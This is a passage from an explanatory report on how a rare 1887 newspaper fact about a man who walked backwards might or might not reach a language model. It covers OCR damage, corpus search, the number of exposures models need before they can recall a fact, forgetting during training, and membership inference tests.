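|---|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 96% | 81% | 69% |
| 10 characters | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| 30 characters | 74% | 21% | 6% |
| 60 characters | 55% | 4.6% | 0.4% |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, a failed search for the full sentence is almost worthless as evidence. If we start with a 50 per cent chance that the corpus contains one copy of the report, that failed search should lower the chance only to 49 per cent, whereas a failed search for a ten-character phrase would lower it to 29 per cent.

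Short phrases are more likely to survive, but they also match more irrelevant documents. A good compromise is to search for pairs of words near one another. At the same error rate, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least two of "Hale", "baker", "miles" and "backwards" are intact, and a researcher can search for all six possible pairs. Some pairs, such as "baker" and "miles", will return many irrelevant documents, and a single smudge could still damage all four words.

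### A search for Hale

The researcher should start by searching the fullest index available for a phrase known to be in it. They can then try short fragments such as "miles backwards", "walking backwards" and "backward walk", with both "40" and "forty". They should also try several forms of the name, because a newspaper might have printed "T. Hale" or "Mr. Hale".

The next searches cover OCR misreadings of the surname. Replacing one letter of "Hale" with any other letter gives 100 possible spellings, including "Hule", "Halo" and "Hall", which a program can try in a few seconds. If OCR misreads 5 per cent of letters, the surname has an 81 per cent chance of being copied perfectly and an almost 99 per cent chance of having no more than one wrong letter. These spellings don't cover other OCR errors, such as a dropped letter, a split word or a symbol, as in "H^le". Many will also be real surnames,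 so it makes sense to search for them together with "backwards".

Searching for the place and date can help when the name is badly garbled. Infini-gram can find documents containing two terms within a chosen distance of each other, such as the name of Hale's town and "pedestrian". The distance may need to be large if the archive treats a whole page as one document, because the date could be at the top and the report thousands of words below. According to infini-gram's documentation, the engine checks only a sample of the matches when a term occurs too often, by default more than 50,000 times, and this can produce a false zero. Such common terms as "1887" and "miles" would therefore be a poor combination.

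Searching for other stories from the same issue can also help. If the corpus contains one of them as part of a full page, the researcher can check the rest of that page for a damaged version of Hale's report.

Approximate search can find some rewordings. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. The program looks for word sequences close to the query and can allow for an extra or missing word. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympic gold medallist" and "olympics silver medalist". Searching a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens usually takes less than 0.3 seconds.

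Yoneda and colleagues tested whether approximate search finds material that exact search misses. They searched a large web corpus for 2,564 questions from AI tests. Exact search flagged 338. Approximate search flagged 36 more, and they confirmed 29 of these by hand as real matches. Eleven of the 29 had the same wording as a test question but different numbers. A search for Hale could likewise return someone else who walked 30 miles backwards, so each result needs checking.

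The program compares individual words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It is also unlikely to recognise a garbled word like "Hnth", so it can't replace the search for misspellings.

Another kind of search compares the meaning of whole passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a passage's content. Cargnelutti and colleagues provide one for each of the 83.1 million blocks of text in their Boston newspaper dataset. A researcher could write an imitation of the missing report, embed it with the same program, and read the blocks with the most similar embeddings. Some embedding programs also place translations close together, which could help find a foreign report. Yoneda and colleagues say this kind of search matches only the broad topic, so it would probably return reports of many other walking matches. The researcher should compare promising results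 with the scanned page, where a damaged name may still be readable.

### Models trained only on historical text

Some researchers train models only on old text, which excludes most of the modern web pages that could have supplied a fact. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Their sources include newspapers, books, periodicals, patents and law reports, but they don't name the newspapers or say how much of the text came from them. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that all the training data was out of copyright and wrote that he hoped they would release it, so outsiders could not yet search it for Hale.

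Poor OCR also reduces how much such a model learns. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary OCR text performed 30 per cent as well as those trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues describe their data much more fully in *A Language Model from 1913* (June 2026). Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion weights, and its training corpus contains 54 billion tokens dated between 1700 and 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of the corpus, and British Library books another 1.7 per cent. The rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers, court records and pamphlets, but the paper lists no newspaper collection.

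This makes TypewriterLM useful for checking whether a feat was recorded only in newspapers. If it names Hale, a library book most likely also described the walk, and the researcher should look for that book. The Harvard collection also includes some journals and other serials, so the source might be one of those. Serials also bring some later text into the corpus, because the catalogue may date a volume by the year its series began. One answer about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 probably came from such a volume.

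If talkie names Hale, the name probably didn't come from a modern web page, but it could have. The model can give some details about the Second World War, which shows that later text got through its date filter, and Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to help train it for conversation. Even an old source could have been a book rather than a newspaper. If talkie named Hale and TypewriterLM did not, that would point more strongly to newspapers, but the difference could also be due to talkie's larger size and almost five times as much training text.

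Small models trained on newspapers also exist. Luo and colleagues mention a family of models, each with 110 million weights, that Sarkar trained on the American Stories dataset. If an American newspaper had reported the walk, a researcher could search that dataset for the report.

A wrong answer from a historical model is very weak evidence that its corpus lacked the report. Luo and colleagues tested several of these models on events from Wikipedia's historical timelines, using only events that a modern model could describe and date correctly. To count as correct, an answer had to give the right year and an accurate detail that was not in the question. The conversational version of talkie answered correctly for 34.5 per cent of 719 events from before its cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 per cent of 576. Models that fail on most well-known events would probably fail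 to name Hale even if his report had been in their training data.

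## How many reports a model must read before it can recall a fact

Even if a search of a published corpus finds all four reports of Hale's walk, the model may not have learned his name from them. Researchers have tried to measure how often a fact must appear in the training text before a model can recall it. Early studies counted documents about well-known facts. More recent experiments add invented facts to the training text, so the researchers know exactly how many times each one appears.

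### Counting documents about well-known facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) used a program that recognises names to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the models' scores. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55 per cent when around 10,000 did.

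The number of relevant documents is larger than the number of exposures, because a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question, so ten relevant documents may amount to three or four exposures.

Four reports do not necessarily give a model a one in four chance of naming Hale, because some trivia questions are easy to guess. Florence, for example, is a reasonable answer for any medieval Italian poet. The program also recognised only people, places and things listed in DBpedia or Wikidata, two public databases that draw heavily on Wikipedia, so it would have missed feats reported only in newspapers.

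Question difficulty does not seem to explain why models do badly on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that when people answered similar questions with the relevant text in front of them, they did best on the rarest facts. To test the effect of the documents directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents from the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

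On questions with few relevant documents, deleting those documents made little difference, because the first model could rarely answer the questions even with the documents in its corpus. This is the more important result for Hale. The experiment was imprecise, since the deletions removed about 30 per cent of the corpus, so the second model also trained for fewer steps.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that different web corpora cover the same trivia facts to a similar degree. The correlation between two corpora's rankings was 0.87 to 0.97, far higher than the 0.15 that Nik Khah found for sentences from novels. More web text therefore mostly adds documents about facts that are already common.

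### Adding and removing documents

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found a more precise way to change what a model reads. The Allen Institute publishes copies of its OLMo 2 models saved at many points in training, along with the training text in its original order. Using models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, Nadkarni and colleagues chose facts, such as the capital of France, that a model began to get right at a certain point. They went back to the previous saved copy, changed some of the text that came next, and repeated that stretch of training.

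In one experiment, researchers replaced every document in a stretch of the training data that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris". If the model had learned the facts only from these documents, its score should have dropped to what it would get by always giving the most common answer. The score fell but stayed between 31 and 67 percentage points above that level. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, in one case 44 per cent of the documents.

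They also tried the reverse, moving relevant documents from the next stretch of training into the current one. The model got more of the facts right than it otherwise would have at that point, but it still missed some, even though it had learned all of them by the end of the next stretch in the original training. Relevant documents therefore helped but weren't always enough for the model to learn a fact, and it sometimes learned one even when they were removed.

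Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several reasons. They had left all the earlier training text in place, only some of the matching documents actually stated the fact, and a model may be able to piece a fact together from several documents. Many other documents discuss France and Paris, but the four reports are the only ones about Hale's walk, so a model would have almost nothing to work from if a developer removed them. The experiments also covered only the early part of training, when the models were quickly learning common facts, and the models chose their answers from a list.

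Chance also affects whether a model learns a fact. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order, and the results still varied. They attributed this to noise from splitting the work across many processors. A model could therefore learn a borderline fact in one run and miss it in another.

### Planting invented facts

Researchers who invent a person know that the training data contains only the mentions they added. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, wrote biographies of 20,000 fictional people and scattered them through educational web pages, for a total of a billion tokens. Each biography gave six facts, such as a birth city and an employer, in one sentence each. Each person appeared 1, 2, 4, 8 or more times, up to 256. For each new appearance, Lu and Zhang shuffled the six sentences and worded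 each one using one of five templates.

Lu and Zhang trained a small model, with 42.5 million weights, on this mixture. To test it, they gave it a sentence from one of the templates, cut off just before the fact, and checked whether it predicted the next token correctly. The model rarely learned facts that it had seen eight times or fewer. Its score passed 20 per cent at roughly 10 exposures and 80 per cent at roughly 100. They call this recall, but the prompts copied the training text, so it is closer to what this report calls encoding. The model might well need more exposures to answer an ordinary question.

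Lu and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether lower-precision arithmetic makes rare facts harder to learn. Developers can save computing power by rounding the numbers in most of the calculations to 4 bits instead of 16. With a 4-bit format from NVIDIA, the model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same score, so a fact that would otherwise take 30 exposures would take about 46. The model's average error in predicting ordinary web text rose by only 2 per cent. Developers usually judge training by that average, so they could easily miss the effect on rare facts. Two models trained on the same corpus, with nearly the same average error, could differ in whether they can recall facts about Hale.

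In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) planted 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They turned each fact into 200 to 300 short passages in each language, written like blog posts, advertisements or forum replies, and tested it with five new multiple-choice questions. Models with 360 million weights scored at about chance on facts they had never seen. Their scores rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and levelled off after around 1,000, by which point the English score was about 96 per cent.

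Each question had four options, so the test measures recognition, and guessing can inflate the scores. Gaber and colleagues also made a second set of facts, about fictional people with common names, and a model scored about 60 per cent on it with no exposures. They suspect that the model had read about real people with the same names, or that the questions were poor. A multiple-choice question about Hale could have the same problem.

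They mainly tested whether a model can use a fact in one language after reading it in another. For a 360-million-weight model trained on English and Arabic, reading a fact in the other language helped only about 1 per cent as much as reading it in the language of the question. With 7 billion weights, it helped about 6 per cent as much. A French report of Hale's walk might therefore be little help to a model answering in English. But French should help more than Arabic, because it shares an alphabet and many tokens with English, and Gaber and colleagues found that shared tokens made a large difference.

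### Why the thresholds differ

These experiments do not agree on a single number of exposures. They used different models and different kinds of test.

| Experiment | Weights in model | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | 176 billion (largest) | Answer a trivia question | About 25% correct at 10 relevant documents, over 55% at 10,000 |
| Lu and Zhang | 42.5 million | Continue a sentence from training | 20% to 80% correct between about 10 and 100 exposures |
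| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | Choose from four answers | Levels off near 1,000 exposures |

The studies disagree partly because they report different points on the learning curve. The range of 10 to 100 covers the middle of Lu and Zhang's curve, while 1,000 is where Gaber and colleagues' models stopped improving. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents, many of which did not state the fact, and Gaber and colleagues suggest this is why learning looked so slow in that study.

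Larger models generally learn more from the same text. On trivia questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B scored over four times as high as the 560-million-weight version. But Lu and Zhang's model seems to have learned from fewer exposures than Gaber and colleagues' models, which were more than eight times as large, so size cannot explain that difference.

The difference probably comes more from the training text and the test. Biographies made up about 7 per cent of the text in Lu and Zhang's experiment, so the model trained on many sentences of that kind, and the test reused a wording from training. Gaber and colleagues trained their models on hundreds of different wordings of each fact, then tested whether the models could apply it to a new question. Lu and Zhang's models also needed fewer exposures when trained on biographies alone than when the biographies were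 mixed with web pages.

A newspaper report of a walking match is unlike any of these texts, so none of the thresholds applies to it directly. But they suggest that a small model would probably not learn Hale's name from four exposures.

### Storing a text without being able to use it

A model can also read a fact hundreds of times and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people, on which Lu and Zhang later based theirs. They trained a model with 124 million weights on one fixed biography per person, repeating the whole set 540 times. When completing a biography, the model then predicted the first token of a fact correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

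They then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It got 9.7 per cent right. Its best result was 33 per cent for birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name. A larger model, with 682 million weights, also failed, even with more repetition (1,350 passes through the biographies).

Varying the text did solve the problem. The score rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. In this experiment, changing the order helped more than changing the wording. Shuffling the original sentences into five different orders gave 70 per cent, while changing only the wording gave 41 per cent.

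To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2 per cent of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text in the biography, not to the person's name alone. With varied biographies, the classifier could identify nearly all the facts as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

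The same could happen with Hale. After training on many identical copies of "Thomas Hale, a baker, walked forty miles backwards on Monday", a model might supply the distance whenever it is given the exact opening words. But it might not connect the walk with Hale when a question mentions him differently.

Real models probably have less trouble with this than Allen-Zhu and Li's did. A real corpus contains many differently worded accounts of famous people, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about people with only one. The model seems to have learned to link facts to names in general. When they also mixed questions about half of the people into the main training, the score for the other half rose to 86.6 per cent, even with one biography each. Web text contains plenty of questions and answers, so commercial models get some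 of this training too.

Results from such small models could still be misleading, but according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), earlier research showed that small models trained on these biographies store and use knowledge in much the same way as large language models. The paper also treats varied wording as essential for learning a fact rather than just memorising a text.

The direction of a question can matter as much as its wording. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) asked models to name a person from facts about that person. When the training text always gave the name before the facts, the models answered almost none of these questions correctly, however the researchers trained them. The 2023 version of GPT-4 had the same problem to a lesser degree. It gave the right birthday for 99 per cent of a set of celebrities, but could name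 only 42 per cent of them from their birthday, birthplace and occupation.

"Who walked 40 miles backwards in 1887?" is a question of this harder kind, because the model must recall the name from the feat. A report that begins "Thomas Hale, a baker, walked" trains it to recall the feat from the name. The sentence "The feat of walking forty miles backwards was accomplished by Thomas Hale" would be more useful, because the name comes after the feat.

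O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found a similar benefit from variety in much larger models. They took already trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights and taught them invented facts, such as the existence of a metal that melts when cooled. For each fact, they trained a model on either one statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples.

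A model trained on the repeated statement could often repeat the fact but not use it. When asked how to melt the metal, for example, it might state the melting point without saying to cool the metal. O'Neill and colleagues calculated a strict score and a lenient score, which also counted answers that merely stated the fact. The lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one after repeated statements, but only 3 to 4 points higher after varied examples. Training for eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the harder questions.

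### What four reports of Hale's walk are worth

Three of the four reports of Hale's walk reprint the first, so they give the facts in the same order and in nearly the same words. At an OCR error rate of 5 per cent, an average of 2.4 of the four would contain his full name, before any editorial cuts or removal of duplicates.

Four independent accounts would help a model recall the fact more than reprints of one account would. One newspaper might have started with the baker, another with the distance, a third might have printed a letter from a rival who doubted the story, and a fourth might have mentioned the walk in Hale's obituary. The training data would then contain the name both before and after the feat, with different words around it. Reprints also differ because of OCR errors and small editorial cuts, but these don't usually change the order of the information.

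It is hard to say how much more the independent accounts would help. Allen-Zhu and Li's models read the biographies hundreds of times, so their results do not show what happens when a model reads four varied accounts once each. Lu and Zhang's model usually needed more than four exposures to learn a fact, even with varied biographies. Independent accounts would improve the odds, but a small model would probably still not learn Hale's name.

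Some developers could create the variety themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite rare but important documents before training, and say that even shuffling the sentences or translating the text can help. Applied to a newspaper collection, this could turn one report about Hale into ten differently worded versions. The small model might also copy the misspelling "Thomas Hule" into all ten.

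### Forgetting between exposures

The spacing of the exposures matters as well as their number. Later training changes the same weights, so a model may have lost part of what it learned about Hale by the time it reaches a reprint.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect the number of exposures needed. Lu and Zhang describe learning as progress towards a threshold, which a fact has to pass before the model can produce it. They leave out forgetting, but we can add it by assuming that a fraction *r* of the progress survives until the next exposure. If each exposure adds one unit, the total just after the *n*th exposure is

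1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … + *r*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = (1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose that each exposure adds one unit of progress and the model learns the fact at five units. With no forgetting, it needs five exposures. If 90 per cent of the progress survives each gap between exposures, it needs seven. If only half survives, the total never reaches two units, so the model never learns the fact at that spacing. Real forgetting is less regular, and nobody knows the right values for a newspaper report, but the calculation shows how a fact can appear repeatedly in the training text without the model ever learning it.

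Reports of the same fact could be very far apart in a commercial model's training data. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, a fact with eight exposures came up about once every 125 million tokens. Four reports spread evenly through a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be 2.5 trillion tokens apart, which is 20,000 times as far. The difference is smaller when counted in training updates, because large models process more text in each update, but it is still likely to be large.

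O'Neill and colleagues measured forgetting by teaching a model 20 facts one after another and then asking about the first 19. The model got 1 per cent of the questions right when they taught every fact with repeated statements, and 46 per cent when they used varied examples. In a further experiment, they taught the model one fact and then ten more, and changed the method separately for the first fact and the later ones. The method for the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model remembered it. The model answered 8 or 9 per cent of the questions about the first fact correctly if the ten later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 per cent if they came as varied examples.

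What a model reads after the report about Hale may therefore matter more than the report's wording. Most of a training corpus is varied, which should help. But this experiment involved only ten later facts and took place after the models' main training, so it doesn't show how much a model would retain after trillions of tokens of ordinary text. O'Neill and colleagues also point out that repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, which could explain part of the difference.

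A model can retain traces of a fact it no longer recalls. O'Neill and colleagues looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it. Learning the fact had raised the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of it, and in the typical case 69 per cent of that increase (measured on a logarithmic scale) remained. Many of the wrong answers contained material from facts the model had learned later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with recall of the older ones without erasing them, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the model could ever produce the older facts again. This interpretation is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models lose the ability to produce a fact sooner than the ability to confirm it.

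### Could a frontier model learn from a single reading?

The most capable commercial models, often called frontier models, are far larger than the ones in most of these experiments, so they may need far fewer exposures to a fact, perhaps only one.

There is some evidence that larger models need fewer reports to recall a fact. Kandpal and colleagues found that scores on rare facts rose steadily with model size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites research in which models with 7 billion weights were significantly better at acquiring facts than models with 1 billion. A frontier model has also been trained on many more names and much more old-fashioned prose and badly scanned text, so it may need to learn less from a report to remember who did what.

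Frontier models should also have room for the fact. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives two estimates of how much knowledge a model can store, about 2 bits and about 3.6 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 2 trillion bits. Picking out one full name from 100 million equally likely ones takes about 27 bits, so the model could store more than 70 billion such names if it stored nothing else.

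But a model with room for a fact may still learn it slowly. The 2-bit estimate comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on invented biographies, where, as Gaber and colleagues note, near-perfect memorisation took about 1,000 exposures. The 2024 paper on storage in their *Physics of Language Models* series uses templates that allow about 11 trillion different biographies of each person, so a model would almost never read the same one twice.

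A single report also has little influence on each update. Gaber and colleagues trained their larger model on about a million tokens at a time, so a newspaper item of 300 tokens would make up 0.03 per cent of a batch. Training on the item once makes its text slightly more probable to the model, and some tests of what a model trained on rely on this effect, but it is far from enough for the model to name Hale when asked.

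Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for the BLOOM models to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They got more than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) weights. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the estimate is over five million times the size of the largest model they measured and holds only if developers keep using the same kind of data and training methods. Developers have since moved to much larger corpora, and can also rewrite documents or train on valuable ones several times.

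A direct test would be to plant invented newspaper reports in the training text of a frontier model, some once and others two, four or eight times, with realistic OCR errors and a mixture of reprints and independent accounts. The developer could then ask the finished model about each one. None of the experiments described here comes close to this. The largest model that Gaber and colleagues trained had 7 billion weights, and the smallest nonzero number of exposures they gave it was 20. Kandpal and colleagues tested a much larger model, but they could only estimate how many times each fact appeared in its training data.

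## Testing whether a given text was used in training

A researcher who has the newspaper report of Hale's walk but can't search the training corpus can use membership inference, which tries to detect the slight improvement in a model's predictions that comes from training on a text. Privacy researchers developed these tests to find out whether someone could learn from a model whose records were in its training data, and copyright holders now hope to use them as evidence. The tests only address whether the report was in the corpus, not whether the model can name Hale.

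### How the tests work

The simplest test gives the model a text and averages the same penalties that the training program computes, one for each token. For a text *x* of *T* tokens, this average is called the loss:

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | all earlier tokens)

If a text had three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/1,000, the penalties would be 0.69, 2.30 and 6.91, and the loss would be 3.30.

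Because training reduces these penalties, a text from the corpus should have a lower loss than if the model had not trained on it. The researcher chooses a threshold *λ* and classifies the text as part of the corpus if *L*(*x*) < *λ*. Raising the threshold catches more of the texts the model trained on but also increases the false-positive rate, the share of other texts the test wrongly flags.

Researchers often report how many training texts a test identifies when its false-positive rate is 1 per cent. They also report the AUC, which is the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random text that was not in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. A test can have a fairly good AUC and still identify very few training texts at a low false-positive rate.

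The main difficulty is that some texts are easier to predict than others. A proverb might have a loss of 1.20 and a smudged newspaper report a loss of 4.45, even if the report was in the corpus and that version of the proverb was not. One solution is to use a reference model, a similar model trained without the text, and subtract:

*R*(*x*) = *L*<sub>reference</sub>(*x*) − *L*<sub>target</sub>(*x*)

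Suppose the proverb has a loss of 1.20 in both models, while the report has a loss of 4.50 in the reference model and 4.45 in the target. Subtracting the target loss from the reference loss gives a score of 0 for the proverb and 0.05 for the report. By this score, the report is more likely to have been in the training data, even though the proverb has a much lower loss.

Researchers who have no reference model use rougher corrections. The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. Another score, Min-K%, averages the penalties for only the least probable tokens:

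Min-K%(*x*) = −(1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*t* in *S*</sub> ln *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | all earlier tokens)

Here *S* is the *K* per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, often 20 per cent. In the report about Hale, these tokens would probably include his surname. A variant, Min-K%++, also adjusts each token's score for the probabilities the model assigned to the alternatives at that point.

### Why early tests seemed to work

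To evaluate a test, researchers need some texts that were in the training corpus and some that were not. Developers rarely disclose which texts they used, so early evaluations relied on dates. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as in the corpus and articles from after the start of 2023 as outside it. Several tests separated the two groups fairly well.

But the groups also differed in their subjects and wording. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes classifiers that did not use the language model at all. One that only counted words identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles at a 5 per cent false-positive rate, far better than the best published test on the same benchmark. The published tests could therefore have succeeded just by recognising older articles.

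A researcher testing old newspapers could make the same mistake by comparing Victorian walking reports with modern articles about walking. The test might separate the two groups perfectly because the Victorian reports contain words like "pedestrian" and "accomplished the feat", whether or not the model was trained on either group.

A fairer evaluation draws the training text and the unused text from the same source. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Pythia models, whose developers published the shuffled training text and copies of the models saved during training. Using a copy saved shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, it compared text the model had already been trained on with text it had not yet reached. Classifiers given only the words scored about 0.5, which confirmed that the two groups were alike. Six published tests, tried on five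 models with up to 2.8 billion weights, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was clearly better than chance.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got somewhat better results from OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights. They matched the two groups on vocabulary, and where possible on date and quality, then tried 18 tests. The zlib test had the best average AUC, 0.68, but averaged only 0.59 on text from the main part of pretraining. It did much better on later training data, mainly because curated mathematics problems were unusually easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, some AUCs shifted by as much as 0.42.

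These results don't rule out better tests. Wang and colleagues mention a stronger method that has worked on pretraining data, but they didn't try it because training the many reference models it requires was too expensive.

### An experiment with a twin model

To measure exactly what training on one document does to a model, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they were trained on it. Comparing two groups of texts can't show this effect exactly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came close to having such a pair of models, using the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

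The researchers started from the copy of the model that the Allen Institute had saved before the final stage of pretraining, which uses 50 billion tokens. They repeated this stage with the same text in the same order, but replaced about 0.2 per cent of the passages with their own documents. They could then compare the result with the Allen Institute's released model, which had almost the same training but without those documents.

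The documents came from 7,814 pairs, nearly all of them real text, including arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. The two documents in a pair usually came from the same source and had a similar length. They were about equally hard for the model to predict before the experiment. A coin flip decided which one to insert in the training data, so the inserted documents should not have differed systematically from the others.

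The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared only once. Banaei and colleagues had searched the released pretraining data and removed any document that shared a passage of 40 or more words with it.

Training on a document once had a small but clear effect. The loss on inserted documents fell by an average of 0.0221 more than the loss on their partners, which makes each token about 2 per cent more probable on average. The loss fell more on the inserted document than on its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs.

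This was rarely enough to identify an individual document. With the twin as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1 per cent false-positive rate the test detected only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents. If one in 500 of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99 per cent of those flagged would have been false alarms.

Much of the difficulty arose because losses also changed, by widely varying amounts, on documents the model had never been trained on. Most of the inserted text was arXiv papers, and the loss on arXiv papers that had not been inserted fell by 0.0421, nearly twice the effect of training on a particular paper. Similarly, training on many newspapers from 1887 could make a model better at predicting Hale's report even if the report was not in its training data.

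The test also depended on having a good reference model, as this table shows for documents inserted once.

| Reference model | AUC | Caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (best score of seven) | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| Model from before the final stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Same training text in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |

Without a reference model, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.519 and zlib had 0.517. These are lower than most of the scores in *OLMo-Detect*, probably because Banaei and colleagues also matched documents on how hard they were to predict. Outsiders could in principle train a reference model on the same text in another order, but only if the developer had published the text and the training recipe.

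Adjusting for the score's variation between tokens in each document raised the share caught from 3.8 to 8.8 per cent. Keeping the original score but setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 16.5 per cent overall, and to 52 per cent for Stack Exchange posts, which are short and often formulaic. Newspaper items are also short and formulaic, so they may be easier to detect than arXiv papers, but only if the tester has a close reference model and similar items that were certainly not in the model's training data.

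### Repeated exposure, forgetting and later training

Documents were much easier to detect when they appeared several times in the training data. The average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, from 0.0232 for arXiv papers inserted once to 0.1593 for those inserted eight times. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the share of papers detected rose from 6 per cent after one exposure to 14 per cent after two, 41 per cent after four and 79 per cent after eight. These percentages are rough because each level above one exposure had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unusual papers could set the threshold.

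Hale's four reports would probably leave a weaker trace than the papers in this experiment, even if four is close to that range. The papers were exact copies, much longer than a newspaper item, and appeared within the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining. The reports would be OCR versions scattered through trillions of tokens.

The effect of a document also faded as training continued. Banaei and colleagues compared copies of the two models saved every 1,000 updates. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates kept at most 21 per cent of their measured peak effect, while those inserted after update 20,000 kept about 82 per cent. But the later documents had less effect to begin with, because the training program makes smaller changes to the weights as the stage goes on. Early and late documents were therefore about equally detectable in the finished model, and a test of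 that model alone would not have shown the fading.

Banaei and colleagues put both models through the Allen Institute's full post-training process, which trains a model to follow instructions and solve mathematics problems, and 89 per cent of the average effect remained. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697 because individual documents' scores became noisier relative to the effect. So if a chat model refused to discuss Hale, that would not mean post-training had erased the statistical trace of his report.

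All of these figures come from one model with 1 billion weights. Banaei and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the preceding 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, so the experiment does not show how well a test would detect a document used near the beginning of pretraining. A larger model might also retain more from each exposure.

### Detecting a collection of documents

A small effect that is hard to see in one document becomes clear when averaged over several. With the twin as the reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the inserted documents had been in the training data, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.

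This number follows from the size of the effect relative to its variation between pairs. The average difference was 0.0221 and the standard deviation was 0.0309, so the ratio *d* is about 0.71. The number of pairs needed is approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)<sup>2</sup> / *d*<sup>2</sup> = 6.19 / 0.51 ≈ 12.1,

which rounds up to 13. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and the 80 per cent chance of detection. With the model trained on the same text in a different order, the test needed 14 pairs. With the model from before the final stage, it needed 87.

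The comparison documents have to be very similar to the tested ones, though. Banaei and colleagues compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data, and in more than 99.9 per cent of trials the test wrongly indicated that the papers had been in it. Adding more papers wouldn't help, because the difference between the two types of document would remain.

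A historian could use a collection test to find out whether a model was trained on a particular newspaper archive. The test would need reports from that archive and matching reports that could not have been in the corpus, perhaps from a neighbouring town's newspaper that nobody had scanned when the developer collected the data. Reprints of those reports might have entered the corpus from other sources, so the historian should choose local items that other editors were unlikely to copy. A positive result would make it more likely that Hale's report was in the corpus, but the developer's filters could still have removed that page.

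### What verified copy counts show

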